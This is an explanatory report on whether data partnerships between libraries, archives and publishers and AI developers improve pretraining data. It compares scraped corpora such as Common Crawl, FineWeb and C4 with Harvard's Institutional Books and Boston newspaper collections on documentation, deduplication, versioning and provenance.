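# Do data partnerships between knowledge institutions and AI developers improve pretraining data?

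## What is a data partnership, and what does scraping leave unrecorded?

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A token is the unit the model reads, usually a word or part of one. Developers train the model in stages, and the first and largest is pretraining. In this stage, the model works through a very large collection of text, its corpus, while the training software adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make the token that actually comes next more probable. Nobody labels the text beforehand. Later stages teach the model to do particular tasks and follow instructions. Pretraining typically makes only one pass over the corpus, or a few (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024, *The FineWeb Datasets*), so a bigger model needs more text, not just more training on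 the same text.

Most of that text comes from scraping, in which automated crawlers copy web pages without any arrangement with the pages' owners. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) gives the mixture of text used for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Filtered pages from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of the web, made up 60%, a second set of web pages 22%, two collections of books 8% each, and Wikipedia 3%.

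In a data partnership, a library, archive, museum, university, scholarly publisher or encyclopedia supplies text to AI developers under a formal arrangement, for payment, with grant funding or as an open release. This is an attractive alternative to scraping because these institutions describe what they keep, while a crawler takes whatever a server sends back. Scraped text is still better documented than its reputation suggests, so the case for partnerships has to start from what that documentation contains.

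### The forms a partnership takes

Most data partnerships take one of four forms. In an open release, developers fund the preparation of a collection and the institution publishes the result for anyone to use, as with Harvard's Institutional Books, a set of digitised library volumes. In a paid feed, customers pay for a steady supply of current text in a convenient format, even where the same text is free to read. Wikipedia's parent foundation sells one. A closed licence lets a developer use a publisher's text on terms that the two sides mostly keep private. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) lists 73 public data deals and cites News Corp's agreement, worth roughly $250 million over five years. In a national programme, a government or a national library assembles text for models in the country's own language.

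The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, instead classifies data collection by supplier in *Mapping relevant data collection mechanisms for AI training* (2025). The librarian Gary Price reprinted the summary (Price (2025), in *Policy Paper*). Some data comes directly from individuals and organisations, including what people type into a chatbot, what a service observes about them as they use it, and what they choose to donate. Other data comes from third parties, either through commercial licensing, often through a broker or marketplace, or through non-commercial practices, which include open data and scraping.

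Paid feeds and closed licences fit under commercial licensing. An open release counts as open data, though "voluntary donation by an organisation" would describe it about as well. A national programme could fit several categories, depending on who owns the text. According to Werner (2025), in *OECD Maps Data Collection Mechanisms Driving AI Training*, the OECD counts Common Crawl among open data initiatives, although a crawler gathered every page in it. The categories track how text reached a developer and whether anyone paid for it, not how well anyone described it. Payment doesn't guarantee a good description. Jia and colleagues argue that aggregators, which collect other people's work and sell it on, often strip out the information about who made it.

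### One web page, from crawl to corpus

It is fair to compare a partnership with scraping done well, and FineWeb is a good example. Penedo and colleagues built this English-language corpus at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, and they published their code with it. The *FineWeb Datasheet*, a supplement to their paper, includes one full record, which comes from a British recipe site and is about a crème brûlée with peanut butter and jam.

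Common Crawl's software fetched the page on 15 October 2021 at 21:20:12 UTC. It routinely records times this precisely. Each crawl also has start and end dates, a name and a public list of its files. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the crawl named CC-MAIN-2026-34 ran from 7 to 20 August and collected 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts. For every capture, Common Crawl's *CDXJ Index* gives the address, the time, the server's response code, the file type, the probable language and the exact position in the archive. It also gives a digest, a short string computed from the content with a standard function called SHA-1. Changing one character of the page changes the digest, so anyone who retrieves the capture can check that the bytes are the same. The archive also keeps the raw HTML, which is the code behind the page. The crawler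 cuts off very large files, at 1 MiB until March 2025 and at 5 MiB now, but Common Crawl's *URL Index* has a column that records the truncation.

The next step is text extraction, which deliberately discards most of the page. Common Crawl offers ready-made plain text, but Penedo and colleagues found it full of menus and other boilerplate. They instead ran an extraction program called Trafilatura on the raw HTML, and small test models trained on its output scored better. Only 69 tokens of the crème brûlée page remain, three sentences of introduction that mention Tony, a chef who suggested toasted peanuts on top, and an "I" who liked the idea. The ingredients and method are missing, and the published record doesn't show whether the extractor or a later filter removed them. It also doesn't identify the "I". A byline or a copyright line at the foot, if the page had one, is the kind of text that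 boilerplate removers are designed to remove. The record does include the path to the raw capture, so a reader could check the original page.

FineWeb then filters the pages. A blocklist of addresses removes adult sites, a language classifier scores each page for English and rejects anything below 0.65 (the recipe scored 0.949), and a set of rules rejects pages with too much repetition or other signs of low quality. About 36 trillion tokens remained after this stage. FineWeb's records include the language score but not the results of the other tests, and pages that failed have no record at all. Someone with enough computing power could in principle recover this information by running the process again, since the code is public and the snapshots are named. Another option was to label pages instead of removing them. Penedo and colleagues describe RedPajama v2, which consists of 84 unfiltered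 snapshots with labels showing how each page would fare under several sets of filters.

Deduplication is the removal of repeated text. The FineWeb team grouped pages with closely similar wording, kept one page at random from each group and deleted the rest. This is sensible for training, but it makes it harder to trace a text to its source. If a food blog had copied the recipe, the team could have kept the blog's copy, and the corpus would then hold the recipe under the blog's address. The fields in the *FineWeb Datasheet* do not include the number of deleted copies or where they appeared. The team also deduplicated each snapshot separately, for model performance reasons, so a page that stayed online for a decade can appear in the corpus many times. Deduplication left 20 trillion tokens, which further filtering cut to 15 trillion.

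The last step is mixing, in which developers usually combine a web corpus with other sources. The *FineWeb Datasheet* recommends adding code and curated collections such as Wikipedia, which may be better formatted than the same material in the crawl. Because FineWeb already contains Wikipedia pages, a developer who does this will have some articles twice, once as anonymous web text and once from a named source. From this point on, the developer keeps any record of the data and often doesn't publish it. Penedo and colleagues point out that the companies behind Llama 3 and Mixtral published their models' parameters but not the pretraining data.

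### Four properties that come apart

The journey of that one page involves four things that people tend to run together as "data quality".

- **Documentation** is a written account of what a dataset contains, how its makers produced it and what faults they know about.
- **Deduplication** means finding, and usually removing, identical or nearly identical texts.
- **Versioning** gives each state of a dataset a fixed identifier, so that someone can recover the exact text later.
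- **Provenance** is the record of where a text came from, who held it, under what rights, and what anyone has done to it since.

FineWeb is uneven across the four. Its documentation is about as thorough as that of any web corpus, but its deduplication is partial by design. For versioning, it has a DOI, a permanent identifier like those journals give to articles. But Hugging Face planned to keep adding snapshots, so a reader who sees only the name "FineWeb" in a model's description can't tell which text the model was trained on. The multilingual successor has a version number as well, with a branch labelled v2.1.0 on Hugging Face's *fineweb-2* page. Provenance varies within the family. FineWeb-Edu is a subset of 1.3 trillion tokens that a classifier rated as educational. In the 2013 records on Hugging Face's *fineweb-edu* page, the crawl-date field is empty, though the snapshot's name still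 gives a rough date.

Other combinations are just as possible. C4, an older web corpus, was built from a single named snapshot with a public script, and its makers had removed repeated passages. But almost nobody knew what it contained until outsiders examined it two years after the crawl. A library could have the reverse problem if it held ten copies of the same book, each perfectly catalogued. So a partnership might improve one of the four and leave the others unchanged.

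### What an address and a digest leave out

A crawler cannot reliably determine who wrote a page, who owns the rights to it, which edition of a text the page contains, or whether the page is a copy.

Scraping can leave the relationship between copies unrecorded, as an example from Common Crawl's own instructions shows. A search of the October 2025 crawl for Common Crawl's "get started" page returns two captures, made two days apart, one at an address with "www" in front and one without. They are almost the same size, and a person would guess that they are one page with a small change, perhaps to a date or a line of code. But their digests differ, which shows only that the bytes aren't identical, and nothing in the index links the two captures as versions of one work. A copy on a different site under a different title wouldn't even have a similar address to suggest the connection.

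Some pages name an author or a licence in their HTML, and the raw archive preserves this information, so a corpus builder could extract it. But neither the CDXJ Index nor FineWeb, which has nine fields, includes a field for author, licence or edition. A builder who added one would be relying on the site's own unchecked statements, and a site that copied an article from elsewhere can name anyone as its author.

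Scraping records rights even less well, because they depend on facts that aren't on the page. *Rethinking AI data*, a 2026 post on the OECD's AI policy site, separates five regimes under European Union law: copyrighted content, personal data, trade secrets, public sector data and open data. A single page can fall under more than one of them. The closest thing to a rights record in Common Crawl's archive is each site's robots.txt, the file in which the site's operator tells crawlers which pages to leave alone. But this file covers only permission to fetch, and the operator may not own the text. Nor do a page's address, capture time and digest show whether it was free to read. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* summarises an investigation that Alex Reisner published in *The Atlantic* in November 2025. He reported that the archive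 holds millions of articles from news sites that normally charge readers, although Common Crawl describes its material as "freely available content".

A web page with the text of *Hamlet* may not name the printed edition it came from, and nothing in the crawl data shows whether the text is a scholarly edition or a school abridgement.

Institutions ought to have better information than crawlers about the works themselves. A cataloguer who has handled a book knows its author, its printing and usually its date, and a publisher knows which rights it holds. A crawler's record describes in detail how the material was collected but contains almost nothing about the work, whereas a catalogue describes the work in detail and contains little about collection.

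### The C4 audit

Audits can show how much this matters in practice, and the best-known audit of a web corpus is now five years old. It examined C4 (the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus), which came from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. Researchers used C4 to train T5 and the Switch Transformer, which were among the largest English models of their day. Its makers published scripts to rebuild it, but running them cost thousands of dollars, so few people had examined the text. Dodge and colleagues rebuilt the corpus, released it for download, and examined its metadata, the text it contained, and the text the filters had removed. The final version had 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens, about a hundredth of FineWeb's size.

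The largest single source in C4 was patents.google.com, which surprised the auditors. Google's site uses machine translation to put foreign patents into English, and more than a tenth of the patents in C4 came from offices that require filing in a language other than English. That figure is an upper bound on the machine-translated share, because some offices also accept translations from the applicant. Many older patents are scans converted to text by optical character recognition, which can introduce errors, and some of these were then machine-translated. C4 recorded the correct web addresses for these documents, but nothing to distinguish their text from text that a person wrote in English.

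The auditors had to estimate when and where scraped pages were written, which a publisher would know. Scraped pages seldom have a reliable date of writing, so the auditors took a million random addresses and looked up when the Internet Archive had first indexed each one. By that measure, 92% of the text dated from 2011 to 2019, though the Internet Archive had records for only about 65% of the addresses and sometimes indexes a page months after its creation. For geography, they used the location of the server, also with reservations, and placed 51.3% of a sample of 175,000 pages in the United States. India, with its tens of millions of English speakers, had 3.4% as many pages as the United States.

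C4's makers dropped every document that contained any word on a list of "bad" words, which was first drawn up to keep a search engine's autocomplete clean. Going by the sizes that Dodge and colleagues report in their audit of C4, this rule removed 30 million documents and 42 billion tokens. That is 8% of the documents but 21% of the text, presumably because a long document has more chances to include a listed word. When the auditors sorted 100,000 of the excluded documents into 50 clusters by topic, only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law and politics. The rule also removed 42% of the documents that a dialect model classed as African American English and 32% of those it classed as Hispanic-aligned English, against 6.2% for White-aligned English. The model was trained on tweets, so its labels for web pages are rough, but rough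 labels alone can't explain so wide a gap. None of these removals can be seen in the finished corpus, so a record of them has to come from whoever runs the filter or from someone who runs it again.

The auditors also searched C4 for text from standard tests of language models, counting exact matches but ignoring capitals and punctuation. The lowest and highest shares both came from QNLI, a test that asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. C4 contained 1.8% of its questions and 53.6% of its sentences. The sentences probably matched so often because the test's makers took them from Wikipedia, and C4 contains a lot of Wikipedia text.

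The web addresses in C4 did let its auditors compare websites. Across the corpus, they found that words near "Jewish" were positive more often than words near "Arab", by 7.5 percentage points. The gap was 4.5 points in *New York Times* articles and absent in those from Al Jazeera. Documentation has improved since then. FineWeb's code, list of filters and datasheet came out on the same day as its paper, so a 2021-style audit of it would have much better documentation to work from.

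### The licence audit

The other large audit, *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023), is about rights, and people often cite it for more than it measured. It traced 1,858 text datasets in 44 popular collections. All of them were fine-tuning datasets, the smaller sets of examples that developers use after pretraining to teach a model particular tasks, so the audit did not cover any pretraining corpus.

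For each dataset, the auditors gathered every licence they could find on three sites where researchers look for data (GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code), in the accompanying paper, and in the collection itself. They then looked for a licence that the dataset's authors had attached to the data rather than to its software. They sorted the results into four categories: commercial use allowed, non-commercial only, academic only, and unspecified. They compared their own classification with what each site displayed.

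According to the audit's abstract, more than 70% of licences were missing and error rates exceeded 50%. MIT Sloan's *Bringing transparency to the data used to train artificial intelligence* repeats both figures, and Jia and colleagues take the second to mean that over half of the datasets with a licence had the wrong one. The counts the auditors published are more mixed.

| Site | No licence shown | Licence shown | Shown licence in the wrong category |
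|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 1,339 (72%) | 519 | 170 (33%) |
| Hugging Face | 1,289 (69%) | 569 | 309 (54%) |
| Papers with Code | 1,299 (70%) | 559 | 81 (14%) |

The figure for omissions is accurate to within about a percentage point. The claim that over half of stated licences were wrong is true only of Hugging Face. The wider "50%+" figure seems to count missing licences as errors, which is defensible but is a different claim. "Wrong" also includes cases where the site showed a licence but the auditors could find none that applied to the data.

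In 286 of the 309 errors on Hugging Face, the listing showed permission for commercial use where the auditors had found a restriction or no licence at all. Longpre and colleagues attribute much of this to contributors who saw a licence on a project's code and assumed that it covered the data. Of the 1,289 datasets with no licence on Hugging Face, 894 had one that the auditors found elsewhere.

Collections also tended to cite the papers behind their datasets rather than the original sources of the text, so volunteers read about 500 papers to identify those sources. Wikipedia was the most common, used in about 15% of datasets. For another 7%, the volunteers could record the source only as "undisclosed web".

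The audit therefore does not measure how many pages in a pretraining corpus have a known licence. Scraped pages are unlikely to do better, since FineWeb has no field for one. But the finding also raises a concern about partnerships, because the audited datasets were more like a collection supplied by a library than pages gathered by a crawler. Identifiable creators had released them on purpose, usually with a published paper, and the hosting sites had a place to state the licence. Most of the licences still went missing after a few rounds of copying and repackaging.

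## What does a library add when it documents its own collection?

Harvard Library's digitised books are a good test because the people who turned them into a dataset published a full account of the work, including its faults. The books also come directly from the library, so they haven't been through the copying and repackaging in which licence details tend to get lost.

The Institutional Data Initiative, a group at the Harvard Law School Library, helps libraries and other knowledge institutions publish their collections as data. Library Innovation Lab (2024) announced its launch that December, with Greg Leppert as executive director. Its first dataset, Institutional Books 1.0, came out on 12 June 2025 and contains 242 billion tokens, less than 2% of FineWeb's total. Harvard Law School reports that users have downloaded the dataset more than 45,000 times. Microsoft and OpenAI supported the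 work on the books with unrestricted gifts, and Meta and the trading firm Jane Street have since also become funders.

### From the shelf to the dataset

Google began scanning Harvard's books in 2006 for Google Books and converted the page images to text by optical character recognition (OCR). Partner libraries can download copies of their files through GRIN, the Google Return Interface. In *Institutional Books 1.0*, Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025) describe requesting every volume on Harvard's list through GRIN by its barcode, the number the library had assigned to the physical book. Google had to convert most of the files before anyone could download them, so retrieval took at least 15 days. Each archive contained the page images, the OCR text, the catalogue information and data about Google's processing.

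The team then looked up each book's copyright status in HathiTrust, a digital library that keeps its own copy of Harvard's Google scans and maintains a database of rights decisions. The lookup was trivial because HathiTrust identifies these scans by the same barcodes with the prefix "hvd". The team released only books that HathiTrust lists as public domain, as public domain in the United States, or under CC0, a formal waiver of rights.

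| Stage | Volumes |
|---|---|
| On Google's list for Harvard | 1,075,899 |
| Retrieved from Google | 1,004,977 |
| Matched to a HathiTrust rights record | 1,004,497 |
| Cleared by that record | 983,510 |
| Released, after the team dropped volumes with almost no text | 983,004 |

The name of each field in the dataset shows where its contents came from. Fields ending in "_src" contain information from the collection, those ending in "_ext" come from an outside source such as HathiTrust, and those ending in "_gen" are the output of the team's own software. For example, language_src gives the language a cataloguer recorded, and language_gen gives a program's guess. Users who distrust the guesses can delete every "_gen" field and still have the catalogue.

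### What a barcode can do that a web address can't

Unlike a web address, which shows where a crawler found some text, a barcode identifies a physical volume and leads to other people's records of it. For example, one volume in the collection consists mainly of tables and graphs, and its OCR text is a jumble. Anyone can enter its barcode in HathiTrust's viewer and look at the pages to see what went wrong. The record also includes, where they exist, the book's ISBN and its numbers in the Library of Congress catalogue and in OCLC, a catalogue that libraries share. Users can look for the same edition elsewhere with these numbers.

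The rights entry includes a status, a code for the reason, and the date the team last checked. This is much more than a crawler can record. HathiTrust lists 196,171 of the volumes, about a fifth of those it cleared, as public domain in the United States only. A developer in another country can exclude them with one filter, or check their status again in a few years. If a rights holder objects to a book, the developer can use its barcode to identify what to remove.

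Catalogue dates have already helped people train "vintage" language models, which learn only from text published before a chosen year. *Institutional Books — Enriched Text* (Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2026) describes two. TypewriterLM's training text is English from before 1913, and 97.7% of it comes from the Harvard books. The corpus of talkie-1930 stops at the end of 1930, and its developers used both the Harvard text and its metadata. By contrast, the auditors of C4 could only estimate the age of its pages. However, a catalogue date generally belongs to the printed volume, so a 1905 reprint of a seventeenth-century sermon counts as 1905.

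### Gaps in the catalogue

The catalogue is far from complete. Of the 1,075,899 records, 729,604 (68%) had a valid date, 466,356 (43%) had at least one subject heading and 106,350 (10%) had a genre. These percentages include about 71,000 records with no scanned book, but excluding them changes little. Even if every valid date belonged to a retrieved volume, only 73% of retrieved volumes would have one.

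Some dates are missing because of how the team defined "valid". Library catalogues use a standard format called MARC, in which a cataloguer can enter "18uu" for a book from an unknown year in the 1800s. The team rejected any date that contained a letter. They also rejected the dates of periodicals, which tend to cover the journal's whole run rather than the individual volume. The original entries are still in the dataset, so a user who needs only the century can often recover it. A few of the accepted dates look wrong. One volume has a date in the 1250s and another in the 1320s, long before European printing. The volumes could be manuscripts, or the dates could be typing errors or years in the Islamic calendar, in which 1320 began in 1902.

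The team could not retrieve 70,922 volumes and does not fully know why. They guess that at least some were never scanned, and that someone uploaded the catalogue records expecting scans that didn't happen. Google's system lists no scanned pages for these volumes, which fits this explanation. But only 70,255 records in the whole collection lack an OCR score from Google, so at least 667 of the missing volumes must have one, which is odd for books that nobody scanned. This small discrepancy is visible only because the library has a list of what should be there, and nobody has such a list for the web.

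### Subjects from a classifier

To fill in the missing subjects, the team trained a small language model to sort books into 20 top-level classes from the Library of Congress scheme, such as Law, Medicine and Science. To create training data, they first assigned common subject headings to these classes, with "Botany" under Science and "Maritime law" under Law, which gave them about 87,000 labelled examples. The model's input was a book's title, author, year and language, plus any general note in the record, but not the subject heading or the text of the book. Its predictions matched the labels for 97.8% of the 1,000 examples that the team had set aside for testing. The team then used the model to label 1,004,511 volumes.

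The 97.8% measures agreement with existing labels, as Cargnelutti and colleagues warn, and no librarian has reviewed the results volume by volume. The model is probably less accurate on the books that needed labels, because every test book had a heading that fitted one of the classes, whereas most of the other books had no heading at all. Its confidence scores were also lower in the full collection, where class averages ranged from 0.82 for general works to 0.95 for medicine, compared with an average of 0.991 on the test. Scores were lower where the model disagreed with the label, averaging 0.825 on those 22 books.

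The team's table of headings also affected the results. One class covers world history and the history of Europe, Asia, Africa and Australia, but the table assigned it only the heading "World history", which produced 511 training examples. The classifier then put 7,839 volumes in this class, less than 1% of the collection, although the catalogue lists "History" as the genre of 19,632 volumes. Books on the French Revolution presumably ended up under some other label. A developer who used this field to balance a corpus by subject would badly underestimate how much history Harvard holds. Military science had 110 training examples and a single test example, and the classifier assigned 7,458 volumes to it.

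Software also detected the languages in each book, with mixed results. It found that a volume catalogued as Latin was about 61% French and 38% Latin, apparently because it prints a translation beside the original. This information is useful for training translation models, and a catalogue entry with room for only one language would omit it. But the software also attributed 652 million tokens to Interlingua, an invented language that dates from 1951, and 539 million to Nigerian Pidgin. Most of the books with known dates were published between 1820 and 1920, so nearly all of this text must be in other languages. The team advises users to compare the detected language with the catalogue's.

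### OCR scores and the line-by-line clean-up

Each volume has two OCR quality scores, both out of 100. Google supplied the first with the files. The team computed the second with OCRoscope, a program that uses a language detector to judge whether chunks of text are likely to be real language. The averages are almost the same, 88.38 and 88.16, but the two scores differ by about 10 points for books from the eighteenth and twentieth centuries. The team could not fully explain why, though the detector's support for only 80 languages could be part of the reason. OCRoscope also works from the text alone, so it would miss OCR errors that still read as fluent text. Finding those errors requires the page images, which the team withheld at launch.

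A third measure, "tokenizability", compares the number of tokens in a text with the number of words. Clean English has roughly 1.25 tokens per word, and garbled words break into more tokens, which lowers the score. English volumes that scored below 30 contained mainly tables, graphs and sheet music. The measure is good at finding books like these, but it can't show whether a particular word is correct.

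The text also needed cleaning. OCR output keeps the line breaks and hyphens of the printed page, and mixes page numbers and running heads (the titles repeated at the top of each page) with the sentences. To rebuild the paragraphs, the team had to identify what each line was. They used Phi-4, a Microsoft language model, to sort 235,168 lines from 5,000 random pages into nine types, such as heading, page number or piece of a paragraph, giving it each line with its neighbouring lines. They then trained a much smaller model on these labels and ran it on 18.4 billion lines from 859,999 volumes in the five most common languages.

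The small model's accuracy was 71%, measured against Phi-4's answers, some of which were probably wrong. The team used the predictions only as a hint, alongside rules about position and punctuation, so the errors matter less. But the small model missed nearly all page numbers, finding only 7 million in about 335 million pages. It also labelled 740 million lines "unknown", a type for which it had been trained on only six examples.

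The clean-up raised tokenizability by 4.6 points on average across the five languages and removed about 1% of the characters. More importantly, the team kept Google's text next to the cleaned version, page by page, so users can choose between them or start again.

Much of this documentation is therefore itself generated, including the topics, the detected languages, the second quality score and the cleaned text. The field names make this clear, but people can misread them. The Corpus of Open Greek, a research dataset, takes 527 million words from the Harvard books and keeps the field ocr_score_src, which contains Google's score. After this single round of reuse, the dataset's Hugging Face page wrongly describes the field as the Institutional Data Initiative's estimate.

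### Later releases

The next version, Enriched Text, appeared in August 2026. Developers who prepare web text usually delete whatever they don't want, and Lowry-Duda and colleagues argue that this works badly for library books. An English-only filter, for example, would discard half of the collection. Their version labels most material instead of deleting it, so users can filter the text as they like. The labels mark title pages, indexes and bibliographies, give the language of each paragraph and identify passages that recur elsewhere. Enriched Text has 217 billion tokens in 983,003 volumes. It leaves out one volume from the previous version, a Dutch index of court decisions that consists of one enormous table.

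The team did delete some text, including 434 million page numbers and 273 million running heads and footers. A simple rule removed most of the page numbers by deleting any short, almost entirely numeric line among the first or last five lines of a page. This rule seems to have worked far better than the previous year's trained model, but it also deleted numbers that belonged to the text. *The American ready reckoner*, which has a multiplication table on almost every page, lost an average of 8.7 "page numbers" per page. The 2025 release still includes the original text, so the tables remain available.

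Models also produced more of the documentation this time. To train the classifier that recognises title pages and indexes, the team used pages invented by a language model, because they couldn't collect good human labels in so many languages. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b generated 150,000 examples, of which 44,532 were usable for the main task. The team reports 97% accuracy, apparently measured on invented pages held back from training rather than on real ones.

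Another new label, bits per byte, measures how poorly a small modern language model predicts a paragraph. Badly garbled text scores high, so the label can help users find it, but old text also scores high. The median falls from about 2.5 for seventeenth-century books to about 1.0 for mid-twentieth-century books, partly because older scans are worse and partly because the language has changed. A developer who applied one cut-off to the whole collection would remove early books along with bad scans.

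Average tokenizability rose from 80.4 in Google's text to 86.6, but in the five languages that the team had already cleaned in 2025, it rose only from 88.6 to 89.2. The team did not rerun OCR or try to correct individual misread words, so those errors remain. The Institutional Data Initiative's Hugging Face page lists a companion paper on extracting and captioning the books' illustrations.

### Public domain books under a noncommercial licence

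The books are in the public domain, but the Institutional Data Initiative's early-access terms permit only noncommercial use of the dataset and forbid redistribution. Anyone who works for a commercial organisation or wants to train a commercial model has to contact the initiative first. Open Future's *Common Pile and Institutional Books datasets chart two pathways for AI Commons* (2025) calls these terms "severe limitations" by the standards of open data, but defends them on the grounds that they give the library bargaining power when the largest AI companies want the text.

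Some users disagreed. In *License discussion*, a thread on the dataset's Hugging Face page, PatentPilotAI (2025) predicted that big companies would take the data anyway and everyone else would stay away. The initiative replied that the final form of the dataset would have a permissive licence. Greg Leppert likewise told a mailing list for Wikimedia researchers that the terms were "time-bounded" and that he wanted to eventually release the text and scans under a more traditional open model. The initiative does not appear to have changed the terms for the 2025 dataset yet.

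It isn't clear whether Harvard can change them on its own. Participants in the thread disagreed about whether Google's contracts with libraries restrict commercial use, and those who discussed Harvard's relied on other libraries' terms and Harvard's public statements. HathiTrust's *Requesting and Using Research Datasets* says that researchers may use volumes digitised by Google only for scholarly research and not commercially, but this applies to HathiTrust's copies, and the conditions on Harvard's could be different.

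A developer has to check both the rights field, which describes the book, and the terms of use, which cover the file. Someone who saw only "public domain" in the metadata could easily conclude that commercial training was allowed. Longpre and colleagues found that contributors to Hugging Face made a similar mistake with code licences.

### The Boston newspapers

*Historical newspapers dataset released* (English, 2026) announced the initiative's other large text collection, from Boston Public Library, in September 2026. It consists of 1,473,635 scanned pages of Massachusetts newspapers from 1795 to 1930. According to the library's records for each issue, everything in the collection was published before 1931 and is therefore in the public domain in the United States.

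The library already had searchable text for its digitised newspapers, but much of it was poor. Old newspapers have narrow columns, decorative type and worn print, and conventional OCR often runs neighbouring columns together. *Institutional Newspapers Pipeline* (Cargnelutti, Brobston et al., 2026) reports that the text in many newspaper collections is good enough only for a rough keyword search that leads a reader to the page image. Boston Public Library gives an example from a Springfield paper of 28 December 1910. In the conventional OCR text, the funeral of a Mrs. Hannan was at the home of "Mrs. Clifford a eyo", and the notice breaks off at the word "Rev". The new text gives the names as Mrs. Clifford Prevost and the Rev. C. Oscar Ford, and includes the burial in Hazardville, Connecticut.

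The team's main idea was to divide each page into pieces before running OCR on it. They marked 47,485 blocks of text and images on 1,020 pages, partly by hand and partly by correcting a model's attempts, and trained a detection model on most of them. On pages not used in training, 93% of the blocks the detection model marked were correct, and it found 91% of the blocks it should have. The model split the whole collection into 83.1 million pieces. The team then ran each piece through both Tesseract, a conventional open-source OCR program, and dots.mocr, a vision-language model that generates text from an image. The whole job would have cost about $25,000 on rented machines, compared with at least $250,000 for OCR with a leading commercial model.

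| Measure | Tesseract | dots.mocr |
|---|---|---|
| Total tokens | 14.7 billion | 16.3 billion |
| Words per piece, on average | 106.4 | 115.3 |
| Different words per piece, on average | 68.8 | 64.3 |
| Tokenizability | 86.85 | 87.35 |

The vision-language model produced more text with fewer different words, probably because Tesseract's misreadings create words that don't exist. Both programs worked on the newly cut pieces, so these figures don't show how much the new text improves on the library's earlier text. They also don't measure accuracy, since a model that generates text can add words that aren't on the page. The best measure would be the character error rate, which is based on the number of corrections needed to turn the OCR text into an accurate transcription. Cargnelutti and colleagues don't report one for the Boston pages.

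Bourne (2025), in *Reading the unreadable*, gives such a figure for a similar project, which used the vision-language model Pixtral 12B on 84,000 pages of nineteenth-century English newspapers and periodicals. The median character error rate was 1%, a fifth of the rate of the next best method. This makes a large gain in Boston plausible, though the model and newspapers there were different. The median also doesn't reflect the worst cases. When Bourne's model received large blocks of text, it sometimes repeated itself endlessly, which pushed the average error far above the median. Cutting pages into small pieces should make this less common, and the Boston team also removed such repetition afterwards.

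Vision-language models also make errors that are harder to notice. On one damaged advertisement, Tesseract produced "Ste age-Revs s may he found", and an earlier version of the team's model produced "Storage-Rooms may be found". Cargnelutti and colleagues call this a helpful hallucination but add that the same mechanism can cause mistakes. A reader can see that "a eyo" is an error, but a wrong surname would look as convincing as "Prevost". The dataset includes the output of both programs and the position of each piece on the page, so a user can look for disagreements and check the scan.

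Other software labelled each piece, and the labels vary in quality. Classifiers labelled the type of content, such as article or advertisement. They were trained on another model's answers, 91% of which were fully correct in a manual check of 600. The team rightly describes its lists of people, places and organisations as experimental. For example, the second most frequent "organisation", after Congress, is "WM", which is probably the old abbreviation for William.

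The language detector doesn't support Yiddish, so the team took the Yiddish label from each issue's catalogue record. Nearly a million pieces from Boston's Yiddish press are correctly labelled as a result. The catalogue data, which came from the Library of Congress, also had errors, and the team had to correct records that placed Boston in the state of New York.

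## Does text from partners contain fewer duplicates?

Partner collections contain far fewer duplicates than raw crawl data, but they have no clear advantage over web text that a developer has already cleaned. Even a well-catalogued library can hold several copies of the same text, because it buys reprints, accepts gifts of books it already has, and keeps anthologies alongside the separate works they reprint. Adding a partner's text to a scraped corpus also doesn't remove the duplicates already in the scraped part.

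### What duplicates do to a model

The best-known evidence on the effect of duplicates comes from Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*. They trained three 1.5-billion-parameter models: one on C4 as published, one on C4 without near-duplicate pages, and one on C4 without repeated strings of 50 tokens. After one pass over the corpus, each model generated 100,000 texts with no prompt. A token counted as memorised if it was part of a 50-token string copied exactly from the training data. The first model's output was 1.9% memorised, compared with 0.19% for the second and 0.14% for the third.

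Duplicates also distort measurements of how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Developers make these measurements on a validation set, a part of the corpus held back from training. Lee and colleagues found that 4.6% of C4's validation pages had a near-duplicate in the training part, as did 14.4% of those in RealNews, a corpus of scraped news articles. They also measured the perplexity, or prediction error, of Transformer-XL, an existing model trained on news sentences. It was 10.1 on validation text with copies in the training data and 23.6 on text without copies.

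Deduplication did not make the models worse at predicting other text, and sometimes made them better. But it doesn't eliminate memorisation. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) suggests this is partly because no method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes of text finds every copy.

In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) kept repeated documents at 10% of the training tokens and varied how many times each one appeared. Models did worst at intermediate numbers of repeats. At around 100 repeats, a model with 344 million parameters did only as well as one trained without repetition with 67% of the computing power. Larger models did worst at fewer repeats, although all the models were small by current standards.

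But repetition can also help. Chudnovsky and colleagues summarise *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) as finding that training on a whole corpus up to about four times does almost no harm. In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026), Li, Gu and colleagues trained models on ordinary web text mixed with a small, high-quality set that appeared between one and seven times. They tested each model on new text of the same kind as the small set. The best number of appearances was about five for mathematics and lower for Wikipedia, code and medicine.

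These results are compatible because Chudnovsky and colleagues repeated documents that were no better than the rest of the corpus, while Li and colleagues repeated scarce text on the subject of the test. Developers already repeat good sources on purpose. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which describes a corpus of public domain and openly licensed text, capped repeats at six per source over a trillion tokens of training. A developer who repeats sources needs to know how many copies of each document the corpus already contains, because five planned repeats of a book become fifteen if the book is already there three times.

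Developers can keep control of repetition by removing the copies but recording how many there were. *FineWeb2* (2025), the multilingual successor to FineWeb, did this and later repeated some documents according to their original number of copies. This helped even in languages where deduplication alone had made little difference.

### How developers find copies

The simplest deduplication method is exact hashing. A program computes a digest, like the one in Common Crawl's index, for each document and keeps one document per digest. This is fast, but it misses copies that differ by even one comma.

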